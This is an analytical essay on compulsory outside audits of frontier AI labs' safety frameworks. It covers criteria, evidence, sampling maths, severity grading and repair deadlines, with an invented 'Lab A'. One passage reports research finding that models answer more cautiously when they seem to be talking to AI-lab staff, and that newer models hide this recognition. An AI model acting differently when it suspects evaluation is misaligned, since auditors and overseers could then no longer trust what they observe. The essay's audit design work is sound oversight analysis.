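This problem is less serious for conclusions about conduct. Accountants check a year's transactions after the year has ended, and an AI auditor could do the same with a year's launches. If a lab skipped an approval in March, an auditor should still be able to find that in the records in December. Procedures also usually change more slowly than models, so a finding that staff routinely bypass the approval step would still be useful when the next model came out. Risks that develop quickly need faster measures, such as testing before launch and incident reports, which California requires within 15 days and New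 York within 72 hours. The critics are right that a yearly audit can't replace these.

### False confidence

Customers may read "the lab passed its audit" as "the model is safe", even if the auditor only checked whether some meetings took place. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto warned that people may also wrongly interpret pre-release tests of models "as safety assurances", in a passage that supporters of SB 53 quoted to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Business Software Alliance adds that a government-approved auditor would carry extra weight with customers and courts, whether or not its methods were sound.

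The worst audit failures have been in other industries. In August 2012, auditors certified that the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi met an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. A fire there the next month killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Foreign buyers who relied on the certificate had less reason to inspect the factory themselves.

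A model may also behave differently when it is talking to an auditor, a problem that factory inspectors don't face. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones don't, which makes the change harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is watching, but Steinhardt doubts that this would reveal new problems before they happened.

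Without audits, the public could still get false confidence from a lab's own unchecked account of its safety. Auditors can also reduce that risk by listing what the audit didn't cover. The clause that California deleted would have helped by requiring auditors to report any protocol too vague to judge. But no law can make journalists and customers read these caveats. The objection about false confidence seems the hardest to answer, and it applies most strongly to a light audit with a short, favourable conclusion.

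### What the critics would do instead

The Frontier Model Forum describes the main alternative, in which a lab chooses outside assessments case by case. Its report doesn't argue against compulsory audits, and it expressly leaves out checks on whether a company has complied with regulations. It summarises what its member firms do or have considered, and identifies three uses for an outside assessor:

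- **Confirmation:** the assessor repeats some of the lab's tests, or examines whether they measure the right thing and support the lab's conclusions.
- **Robustness:** the assessor applies different methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor lends the lab expertise that it lacks, for example in biosecurity.

The lab decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go. A brief confirmation may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may need both confirmation and independent testing. This is a more sensible way to use scarce experts than an annual audit, and it can more easily produce results before a launch, when they are most useful.

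The weakness of voluntary assessment is that a lab can narrow the question, choose a friendlier assessor or decline altogether if it suspects the findings would be embarrassing. California and New York do little to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that large developers in both states must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A lab could comply by truthfully reporting that none did. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that New York leaves the matter almost entirely to developers, and calls for compulsory assessments.

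The Business Software Alliance would rather require companies that build or use high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments, which set out a system's likely harms and what the company has done about them. These assessments are useful, but the company writes them itself. Large labs already publish similar material, and an audit is meant to check whether it is true.

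Others want more evidence and more evaluators first. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. They don't oppose verification, and much of what they recommend would improve audits.

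Building capacity first is a reasonable plan if somebody sets a date for the next step. The Business Software Alliance called AI auditing "immature" in *BSA Letter to California's Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025), and a year later it called a state scheme premature. It may have been right both times, but it didn't propose a date by which the field should be ready, whereas California's deleted clause and the Illinois Act both set one.

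## How an auditor would test a lab protocol by protocol

Auditors will have no agreed method for frontier labs when the Illinois duty begins in 2028. But accountants and security auditors have long tested whether companies follow their own procedures, and researchers have begun to adapt those methods to AI. An auditor would list the protocols, turn each into criteria and decide what evidence would show that the lab met them. The auditor would then check whether each procedure could work, test whether it worked during the year, and record a result.

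### Listing the protocols

The auditor reads every version of the framework that applied during the year, sentence by sentence. One sentence often contains several protocols. For example, a lab might write that it tests every model for biological and cyber risk before release, and that its safety committee reviews the results. That is three protocols, because the lab could run the biological tests, skip the cyber tests and still hold the committee meeting.

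An Illinois auditor must add to the list the duties that Section 10 of the Act imposes on every large frontier developer. Several are easy to check, such as the duty to publish a transparency report no later than the launch of a new model. The auditor should also compare the list with the ten subjects that the Act requires a framework to address. If the lab has written nothing about one of them, it has breached Section 10, and the auditor can establish this without testing any protocol.

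The Act's deadlines for reporting incidents would make good audit criteria, but the required audit may not cover them. A lab must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These deadlines are in Section 15 of the Act, and the required audit covers only Section 10. Unless the lab repeats them in its framework, it is unclear whether the auditor would have to test them.

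The list may run to dozens of protocols, and the auditor can't examine them all in equal depth. Auditors of American listed companies face the same problem with financial controls. Their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), addresses it in the standard *AS 2201*, which directs them to concentrate on the areas of highest risk and lets them skip controls whose failure couldn't matter much.

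*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding a lab's areas of highest risk by tracing how a harm could happen and which steps could stop it. For a major cyberattack using the lab's model, those steps include the test that should reveal the model's ability to help with one, the decision to launch, the filter that should block dangerous requests, the monitoring that should detect misuse and the team that should respond. An auditor should put the most work into testing the protocols behind those steps.

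Homewood and colleagues describe a different approach, where the reviewer tests a random set of controls for each of the lab's objectives. Random selection makes it harder for a lab to guess where the auditor will look, but it could leave out the protocol that matters most. An auditor could combine the two by testing every high-risk protocol thoroughly and choosing at random which of the others to examine closely. An Illinois auditor shouldn't ignore the lower-risk ones altogether, because the Act requires the lab to comply with the whole framework.

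### Turning a protocol into criteria

A criterion has to be precise enough for two competent auditors with the same evidence to agree on whether the lab met it. "We test models for biological risk before release" is too vague because it doesn't specify which tests the lab must run, on which version of the model, or whether a preview for ten customers counts as a release. A usable criterion would be "The lab ran all five tests in its biological protocol on the final version of each model, and recorded the results, before anyone outside the company could use that model."

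Some commitments describe an outcome and leave the lab to decide how to achieve it. For these, Homewood and colleagues suggest writing down the outcome and then listing the controls that support it. Their mock example concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The outcome is that the safety case stays accurate after the model's release. The five controls are:

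- two named people who monitor the safety case;
- a procedure for the on-call engineer to escalate incidents;
- a system for sorting feedback from users;
- a review of possible threats every quarter;
- a meeting about the safety case after each release.

An auditor can answer yes or no to each of these. But a lab could have all five in place and still have an inaccurate safety case, if the two monitors were busy and the meetings were short. So the auditor should also test at least part of the outcome. If the safety case claims that the lab reviews every flagged conversation within a day, the auditor can check last month's review times.

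Yes-or-no criteria work less well for promises about the quality of a process. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a lab that promises to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. They set out five levels, from little or no forecasting to consistently outstanding accuracy. The usual target is the third level, where the lab forecasts consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. An auditor could turn that level into a criterion without adopting the whole scale.

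Whatever form the criteria take, the auditor should set them before looking at the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as scientists do for clinical trials. Otherwise an auditor who finds that a filter blocked 93% of dangerous requests may be tempted to decide that 90% was enough.

### Six kinds of protocol

The criteria in this table are illustrations. A real auditor would take the numbers and deadlines from the lab's framework.

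| Kind of protocol | Sample criterion | Evidence expected | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The lab ran every listed test on the final version of each model before launch and compared the results with its threshold | Raw results, test code, model version numbers, dated comparison | Repeat some of the tests on the same version; compare scores and dates |
| Safeguards before release | On launch day, the filter covered every public route to the model and blocked at least 95% of an agreed type of dangerous request | Settings history, filter logs, the lab's own test results | Send new requests by every route, using the launch-day settings |
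| Security of model weights | The lab removed each person's access within 24 hours of its expiry | Staff and contractor records, access lists, system logs | Compare expiry times with removal times; try to log in with an expired test account |
| Incident response | The lab reported each critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred | Alerts, incident files, staff messages, the report itself | Trace each incident from the first alert to the report; run an unannounced drill |
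| Decision-making authority | The named executive approved each launch in writing after receiving the full test results | Approval, papers sent to the executive, minutes, release log | Put the results, approval and launch in order of time; look for unresolved objections |
| Internal use of models | The lab assessed each model's risks before staff outside the research team could use it | Internal access logs, computing records, risk assessments | Build a list of internal models from the logs and look for an assessment of each |

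For capability thresholds and safeguards, the auditor has to know that the model the lab tested is the one it released. Gomez and colleagues suggest using cryptography to check this. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file of model weights, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprints of the tested and released models match, the lab released the weights it tested. It might still have changed the filters or instructions around the model, so the auditor also needs the settings history.

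A complete file of approvals is weak evidence about decision-making authority, because a committee that approved everything without reading it would produce the same file. Gomez and colleagues would have the auditor look for cases in which the framework stopped or changed a launch, and for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Finding no case in which the framework changed anything is a good reason to interview the people who attended the meetings, but it isn't a failure in itself, because the lab may have had an easy year.

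The auditor can't rely on the lab's list of internal models, because a model that nobody assessed may also be missing from the list. Records of computing use and staff access are a better starting point.

A lab may not have any incidents serious enough to report. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In a year without one, the auditor can examine near misses, such as attacks that the lab detected and blocked, and run a drill. Sending an invented alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday would probably reveal more than reading the written procedure.

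Labs may also have deleted the records the auditor needs. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical finding in which a company's normal deletion schedule had destroyed key data before anyone investigated an incident. Their sample recommendation mentions keeping records of flagged sessions for 90 days. That might be long enough for an investigator, but an annual auditor who arrived in December would find nothing from March. The auditor should therefore tell the lab before the year begins which records to keep. Customers' conversations are private, so for some protocols the lab might keep only a random sample under tight restrictions.

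### Which evidence to trust most

An auditor can usually rank evidence in this order, starting with the most reliable:

1. re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the lab's test or procedure;
2. system logs, which computers create automatically, such as the time an account lost access;
3. contemporaneous records, which people wrote at the time, such as minutes and approval emails;
4. interviews with staff;
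5. management statements, in which executives confirm that the company complied.

This order applies general principles from the PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than internal sources alone. Under the standard, asking employees isn't enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control was effective. If the safety team says it always tests before launch, the auditor still needs to see the test and launch dates.

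The order has exceptions. An auditor who repeats a test in December learns what result it gives, but needs a log or other record from March to show that the lab ran it then. Logs deserve less trust if the engineers whose work they record can edit them, so the PCAOB requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of a company's data or the controls that protect it. Interviews can also reveal things that no record shows.

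Extra evidence of the same weak kind doesn't help much, because ten members of one team may all repeat the same mistaken account. Watching staff at work also has limits, because they may take more care when an auditor is present. When two sources conflict, the auditor has to find out why. If the minutes show that the committee approved a launch on Monday but the release log shows customers had the model the previous Friday, the minutes can't count as evidence of approval before launch.

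When repeating a model test, the auditor also has to allow for chance. Suppose a lab reported that its model correctly answered 30 of 200 questions about dangerous pathogens (15%). The auditor asks 200 new questions of the same difficulty, and the model gets 38 right (19%). If the model's ability was the same in both tests, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear nearly three times in ten, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the lab understated the danger. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would cast doubt on the lab's result, and ask more questions if 200 are too few to detect it.

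### Checking the design, then the operation

Before testing whether a procedure worked in practice, the auditor checks whether it would achieve its purpose if staff followed it, which auditors call design effectiveness. They often begin by following one case from start to finish and comparing what staff did with the written procedure. A procedure would fail this check if it required a safety officer to approve each launch but gave that officer no power to delay one. So would a procedure that removed access to model weights when the personnel department reported that someone had left, if the department kept no records of contractors, because departing contractors could keep their access.

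In a compliance audit, the auditor checks only whether the procedure could deliver what the lab promised.

If the design is sound, the auditor tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the procedure worked in practice throughout the year. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, to show why both steps matter. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, so an auditor who read only the documents might have been satisfied. But the company hadn't fixed known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them.

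An auditor of a lab should spread the tests across the whole year and, if the lab changed a procedure in June, test the old and new versions separately. Under AS 2201, by contrast, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial controls are effective on a particular date, normally the end of the year. That makes sense for accounts because a company that finds an error in November can correct it before publishing its annual figures, but a lab that releases a dangerous model in March can't undo the release by improving its procedure in November.

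### An invented example: Lab A

Lab A, an invented company, had revenue of $600 million last year and has trained a model above the Illinois computing threshold, so it must have an annual audit. In its framework, Lab A promises to remove expired access to model weights. Before the year starts, Lab A and its auditor agree on a criterion: when someone's permission expires because they have left, changed teams or finished a project, Lab A must remove their access within 24 hours.

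The auditor first needs a list of every permission that expired during the year. Lab A offers its list of completed removals, but that list would omit any account someone forgot to remove. So the auditor builds a new list from personnel records, contractors' agreements and project end dates, and finds 1,400 expired permissions.

The procedure looks well designed. But Lab A's staff recorded the removals as free-form notes in an old ticket system, so a person has to read each one. The auditor draws 59 cases at random.

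To see why the sample needs 59 cases, suppose Lab A had missed its deadline in 5% of all cases. Each randomly chosen case would then have a 0.95 chance of being on time, and the chance that all 59 were on time would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048. If Lab A's true failure rate was higher than 5%, a clean sample would be even less likely. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 cases can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, while a sample of 58 would fall just short of that confidence level.

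More generally, if *p* is the highest failure rate the auditor will accept, the auditor needs a clean sample of at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) cases, where ln is the natural logarithm. That gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

The auditor still has to choose the limit. Among 1,400 expired permissions, a 5% failure rate would mean Lab A removed access late, or not at all, in 70 cases. A thief needs only one account, so an auditor might well insist on the 1% limit and check 299 cases.

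Now suppose that the auditor finds three failures among the 59 cases. The failure rate in the sample is about 5.1%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher if the auditor happened to draw a lucky sample. To find out how much higher, the auditor looks for the failure rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain three failures or fewer only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^59 + 59*p*(1 − *p*)^58 + 1,711*p*²(1 − *p*)^57 + 32,509*p*³(1 − *p*)^56 = 0.05

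The four terms are the chances of finding exactly zero, one, two and three failures. The solution is about 0.126, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 12.6%, or roughly 176 of the 1,400 cases. Lab A hasn't shown that it met even the 5% limit.

If Lab A asks for another sample, the auditor may draw one but can't discard the first. Even if the next 59 cases were all clean, three failures in 118 would leave the upper limit at about 6.4%.

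The auditor also needs to investigate the three failures, which are more serious if anyone opened the weights after their permission expired. The access logs may show whether this happened. If all three people were contractors, the failures may share one cause in how Lab A handles contractors, and the auditor should check every contractor on the list.

The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the cases at random. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors apply results from hand-picked cases to all the others, although picking suspicious cases is often a good way to find failures. If a filter blocks 59 random dangerous requests, the auditor has learned something about ordinary misuse, but the result overstates how well the filter would stop a determined attacker, who will keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

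If Lab A had recorded the expiry and removal times in a form a computer could compare, the auditor could have checked all 1,400 cases instead of a sample, making the audit cheaper and more convincing. PCAOB lists this kind of automated check among the situations where checking every case may be appropriate.

### Why the auditor must examine every release

Many of a lab's most important protocols apply to releases, which are far less frequent than changes to staff access. Suppose Lab A releases six models in a year and skips the required safety approval for one of them. An auditor who checks three releases at random has a 50% chance of missing the failure. Checking five still leaves a one-in-six chance of missing it.

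The auditor therefore has to examine all six launches. One skipped approval could do more harm than dozens of late access removals, and six sets of launch records are few enough to read in full. PCAOB's examples of when to test everything include "a small number of large value items", which is a fair description of a lab's releases.

Checking all six launches shows what Lab A did in them, but it is much weaker evidence about how the lab will behave next year. If the auditor treated six clean launches as a random sample of Lab A's general behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 39%. The auditor can state that Lab A followed the protocol in every launch that year, but shouldn't conclude that the procedure is reliable.

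### Recording the result

Homewood and colleagues mention several possible scales, including pass or fail, and a three-level scale with partial compliance in the middle. They also accept that a reviewer will sometimes have too little information to decide. Together, these suggest four ratings:

| Rating | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence satisfies the whole criterion | Lab A tested all six models before launch |
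| Partly met | Lab A did a distinct part of what it promised | It ran the biological tests on all six models but the cyber tests on only four |
| Not met | Lab A failed to do the main thing it promised, or failed more often than the agreed limit | It launched all six models before testing them |
| Not testable | Nobody could reach a fair conclusion from the criterion or the evidence | The protocol requires "appropriate" tests and defines nothing further |

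An auditor can easily end up rating every awkward result "partly met", because that rating upsets nobody. The auditor can discourage this by agreeing in advance what counts as a distinct part, and by putting the numbers next to the rating so that it is hard to misread, as in "Partly met: cyber tests on four of six models". The rating doesn't show how dangerous the failure was, so the auditor has to grade that separately.

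The auditor should also give the reason for each "not testable" rating, because only some reasons are the lab's fault. A protocol for responding to stolen weights may be untestable beyond a drill because nobody stole any. Another may be untestable because the lab wrote it vaguely or deleted the logs. If the lab has the evidence but refuses without good reason to show it, the auditor should normally record "not met", since "not testable" would reward the refusal. Brundage and colleagues likewise advise holding an unjustified refusal against the lab.

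### When the auditor can rely on the lab's internal audit team

Many large companies have an internal audit team, whose members check their colleagues' work and report to the board. Such a team could save an outside auditor a lot of time. Gomez and colleagues point out that its members know the company's systems, can follow repairs over several years and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company. The weakness is that the company employs them. Some may also have come from the safety team and might end up checking procedures they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old work.

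The Institute of Internal Auditors, which represents internal auditors, calls internal audit "uniquely equipped" to evaluate a company's controls objectively. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. These positions are compatible as long as the outside auditor uses the internal team's work as evidence and doesn't just adopt its conclusions.

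American financial auditors already have rules for when an outside auditor can use an internal team's work. As the IIA explains, the outside auditor must first assess the team's competence and objectivity. Under AS 2201, the auditor shouldn't use the work of people with little of either quality, however much they have of the other. The PCAOB adds that outside auditors should do more of the work themselves when a control is riskier.

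Suppose Lab A's internal auditors report directly to the board, have never worked on access control, and checked 200 access removals during the year. The outside auditor could repeat 20 of those checks. If all 20 results match, the internal work is probably usable, but by the same calculation as before, this shows with 95% confidence only that the internal team's error rate is below about 14%. That might be enough for access to office software, but the outside auditor should still draw a separate sample for access to model weights.

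Companies have promised internal teams under the White House accord, but an outside auditor should treat a team's reports with caution if the team answers to the executive responsible for launching models on time. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks at frontier labs covered compliance with safety frameworks, so the first outside auditors may have little internal work to use.

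### What to do about "adequate safeguards"

Suppose Lab A also promises to "apply adequate safeguards before release". An auditor can confirm that Lab A applied some safeguards, but can't test whether they were adequate. One auditor might send 1,000 dangerous requests, see the filter block 970 and call it adequate. Another might read the 30 answers that got through and call it inadequate. A larger sample wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Lab A never set a pass mark.

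Real frameworks contain similar wording. OpenAI's, for example, requires that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk. Homewood and colleagues quote another example from Google DeepMind, which expected the measures needed for each of its security levels to "evolve substantially". They suggest the company specify which sources it will use to update those measures, how it will choose between them and who will be responsible for putting them in place. An auditor could check all three, even if the measures kept changing.

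It is usually best for the lab and the auditor to agree on criteria beforehand. Lab A might agree that its safeguards are adequate if the filter blocks at least 99% of a large set of dangerous requests and if three specialists can't get round it in a week. But Lab A would have a reason to bargain for an easy test, and the auditor might accept one to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and pass marks, and not just check the ones the company has chosen. Publishing the criteria would also help, because outside experts could object to a pass mark that was too low, but the auditor would still have to keep the test questions secret.

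If the auditor defines "adequate" in December and applies the definition to a model that Lab A released in March, Lab A can fairly object that it never agreed to that test. New criteria should therefore apply from the start of the following year.

An auditor could instead use an outside standard, which Lab A couldn't bargain over. Financial auditors routinely do this under AS 2201, which requires them to use the same recognised criteria for controls that the company's managers use. Frontier safety has nothing similar yet, but information security has ISO 27001, an international management standard. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic already has a certificate for it. An auditor could use that standard to interpret a vague promise about passwords or staff access, but it wasn't written for judging whether a filter against biological weapons is good enough.

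If there is no agreed criterion and no suitable standard, the auditor should report the protocol as untestable. This is honest and takes little effort, but it leaves the public without an answer about what may be the lab's most important safeguard. It could also suit a lab that would rather be called vague than unsafe. To make an untestable verdict less attractive to labs, the auditor can propose a precise replacement in the published report and check the following year whether the lab adopted it.

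For Lab A's first audit, the auditor would probably have to use all three approaches. It could apply an outside standard to the security promises, report "adequate safeguards" as untestable for the past year, and agree with Lab A on a pass mark for the coming year.

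## How findings are graded and how fast they must be fixed

When a lab fails a criterion, the auditor has to describe the failure well enough for someone to fix it. Auditors in other fields usually write up a finding in five parts: what the rule required, what they found, why it happened, what harm it caused or could cause, and what the company should change.

Lab A, the invented company, removed access to model weights late in three of 59 sampled cases. Suppose all three people were contractors. The auditor then checks all 160 contractor permissions that expired during the year and finds 46 late removals. The finding might look like this:

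| Part | Lab A's finding |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Remove access to model weights within 24 hours of its expiry |
| What the auditor found | Lab A removed 46 of 160 contractors' permissions late, one of them by 71 days |
| Cause | The purchasing department keeps contractors' end dates in a spreadsheet that the access system doesn't read |
| Consequence | Former contractors could still open the weights, though the logs show that none did and a separate control blocks large downloads |
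| Recommendation | Make each contractor's access expire automatically when the contract ends |

The cause is often the hardest part to get right. Lab A's managers might blame a forgetful administrator, but reminding that person wouldn't help if nobody passes on contractors' end dates. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) suggests that companies also compare the failures with work that went well. Lab A might notice that its personnel system sends an alert when an employee leaves, but not when a contractor does.

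Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. For example, Lab A could show that one contractor had signed a new contract, which would cut the count from 46 to 45, but it shouldn't be able to bargain over how serious the finding is.

### Grades of severity

No law or agreed standard defines severity grades for frontier labs. One possible model is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a cloud provider rates each weakness by the effect an attack could have, from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). The provider also judges whether the weakness is likely to be exploitable and whether attackers can reach it over the internet.

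An auditor could similarly grade each finding about a lab by how bad the result could be and what other safeguards were in place to prevent it.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The failure left a realistic route to catastrophic harm, and no other working safeguard blocked it | One public route to a model had no filter against requests for help with biological weapons |
| Major | An important safeguard failed, but another still gave real protection | Former contractors could open the weights, but a separate control blocked large downloads |
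| Minor | The lab broke a commitment in a way that hardly affected catastrophic risk | The safety committee circulated its minutes two days late |

Lab A's finding is major on this scale, as long as the auditor has tested the download control. If nobody has tested it, the auditor should assume it might have failed and grade the finding critical. FedRAMP similarly requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence otherwise.

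FedRAMP lets providers rate the severity of their own weaknesses, but warns that careless or dishonest ratings will count against their certification. A lab would also benefit from having its findings rated less severe, so the auditor should set the ratings. FedRAMP also requires reports to show each weakness's earlier and current ratings. If a lab's list of findings showed both, nobody could downgrade a critical finding to a minor one unnoticed.

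### When a low failure rate is material

The Illinois auditor must describe "material deviations", but the Act doesn't define the term. A deviation is material if it would change a reader's view of whether the lab complied. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit. In 1999, however, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on a percentage alone.

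For catastrophic risks, a percentage of the company's finances is a poor measure of how serious a finding is. Suppose a failure created a one-in-10,000 chance that Lab A's model would cause $1 billion of damage that year. The expected loss would be $100,000, or less than 0.02% of Lab A's $600 million revenue, and an accountant might ignore an error of that size. But if the damage happened, it would total $1 billion, and most of it would fall on people outside the company who never agreed to the risk.

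A low failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attacker who sends 1,000 different requests gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

After 3,000 requests, the probability is about 95%. One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so the auditor should read the answers that got through before deciding how much they matter.

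Any failure that opened a realistic route to catastrophic harm should count as material, however rarely it happened. A failure can also be material even if nobody was in danger, for example if an executive secretly overrode a required safety approval for a harmless model. Several minor failures can be material in combination. For example, an attack could go unnoticed if alerts arrived late, nobody was on call at weekends and the logs were incomplete.

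### Illinois sets no deadline for repairs

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor's report must explain any deviation "and its rationale", and include any recommendations for improving the lab's policies and processes. The enrolled Act, the final text that both chambers passed, sets no deadline for fixing problems, and neither did the earlier engrossed version. The Act also doesn't require a lab to accept the recommendations, reply to them or tell anyone what it did about them.

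The Act requires more follow-up on an employee's complaint than on an auditor's finding. If a covered employee reports a violation through the lab's anonymous channel, the lab must update that person every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter.

Labs face some indirect pressure to fix faults. The maximum penalty triples after a first violation, so a lab that left a fault unfixed could pay more the following year. The Act doesn't specify whether one continuing failure counts as several violations. A lab that publicly claimed to have fixed a fault when it hadn't might also break the rule against false statements.

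Lab A could also get rid of its finding by changing the 24-hour limit to 30 days. The auditor should then record that Lab A withdrew the commitment, not that it fixed the fault.

### The EU: one month to answer

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a yearly independent audit. If the result isn't "positive", the platform has one month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do (Article 37(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). It may decline a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The European Commission has set a template for these reports.

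This makes it hard for a company to ignore its auditor, and a month is long enough to write a reply. X (2025), for example, dated its implementation report September 2025, the same month as the audit report. But the deadline applies only to the plan. Article 37(6) sets no date by which the measures must work, so a platform can meet the deadline by listing what it intends to do.

A platform can also avoid having to produce an implementation report by getting a positive audit result, which a loose benchmark makes more likely. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms themselves had defined the compliance benchmarks disclosed in the first audit reports.

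### American accounting firms: twelve months in private

The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies. When it criticises a firm's quality controls, it must keep that criticism secret for at least 12 months. If the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, the criticism never becomes public. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes it, unless the firm persuades the Securities and Exchange Commission to overturn the decision. The PCAOB's staff expect the firms they inspect every year to send a preliminary repair plan within 60 days.

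A firm that wants to protect its reputation has good reason to make the repair. But the Board asks only for "substantial, good-faith progress". PCAOB's *1.03 Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* quotes this standard, though the Board hasn't endorsed the guidelines. A firm can therefore keep a criticism secret even if it hasn't finished the repair. To limit this, the staff give credit for unfinished work only if the firm couldn't have finished it within the year and can show a project plan and the steps it has already taken.

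The firm's clients and investors don't know about the weakness during that year. A lab could release several models in that time. Illinois couldn't offer labs this secrecy anyway, because labs must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days. A lab could still benefit from fixing a failure early, since an auditor could record both the failure and the repair in the same report.

### Federal cloud security: hours to months

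FedRAMP sets different repair times for different weaknesses. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives these maximum times for Class D, the class of cloud service with the shortest limits:

| Rating | Likely exploitable and reachable over the internet | Likely exploitable but not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
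| N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Until this year, FedRAMP gave providers 30 days to repair critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate risks and 180 days for low ones. FedRAMP's new rules become compulsory on 7 December 2026, a date it brought forward after the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies in June to repair the most dangerous weaknesses first. Agencies have three days to repair the worst of them, according to SecurityWeek. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following the rules after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026).

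These deadlines encourage providers to reduce the danger quickly. A provider can meet a deadline by partly fixing a weakness so that its rating falls, which gives the provider longer to finish. This is sensible in an emergency, but it also lets a provider make a series of small improvements without ever removing the weakness.

Providers have other ways to gain time. They choose the rating, and the time limit runs from when they evaluate a weakness, not when they discover it. The rules say providers "should" meet the limits, not that they must. If a provider hasn't fully dealt with a weakness after 192 days, it has to label the weakness "accepted" and explain why. The older rules also had exceptions. FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* lists one for faults that a provider couldn't repair until its own supplier issued a fix, though the provider still had to reduce a high risk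 to a moderate one within 30 days.

### Deadlines that might suit a lab

No regulator appears to have tried any of these systems on a frontier lab's safety findings. FedRAMP's is probably the best starting point, because a missing filter and a late set of minutes shouldn't have the same deadline. To stop a lab from using a temporary measure to postpone the real repair, the auditor could set separate deadlines for each:

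- For a critical finding, the lab contains the danger within 24 hours and completes the repair within 30 days.
- For a major finding, it contains the danger within a week and completes the repair within 90 days.
- For a minor finding, it completes the repair before the next annual audit.

The deadline for fixing a problem should run from the day the auditor tells the lab about it. If the lab could wait for the signed report, a critical fault found in January might still be unfixed in March.

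Some faults in AI systems can't be fully repaired. For example, a lab can block a known way of tricking its filter, but nobody knows how to guarantee that no other trick will work. FedRAMP distinguishes mitigation, which reduces a danger, from remediation, which eliminates it. The auditor should list a fault like this as mitigated but not remediated, with a date for testing it again.

### What proves a repair

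The PCAOB's staff judge a repair by whether the firm has changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, whether it could solve the whole problem, whether the firm has put it into practice, and whether it is working or likely to work. The warning signs in the discussion draft include repeated training courses, optional tools, and monitoring programmes that track only activity.

For each finding, a lab should be able to show the auditor:

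1. a named person who is responsible for the repair and has the authority to carry it out;
2. a date for finishing it;
3. temporary protection that works until then;
4. evidence of the change, such as the old and new settings;
5. a successful retest after the new safeguard has run for long enough.

The lab should also find out whether anyone exploited the fault before the repair. CISA (2026) requires federal agencies to do this in some cases, because patching a system doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside it.

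How long a safeguard must run before the retest depends on how often the lab uses it. Lab A has about 160 contractor expiries a year, so it would take nearly four and a half months to collect the 59 clean cases needed for the 5% limit, and almost two years to collect the 299 needed for the 1% limit. An auditor who wanted the 1% limit would also have to test the software directly, for example with hundreds of dummy accounts.

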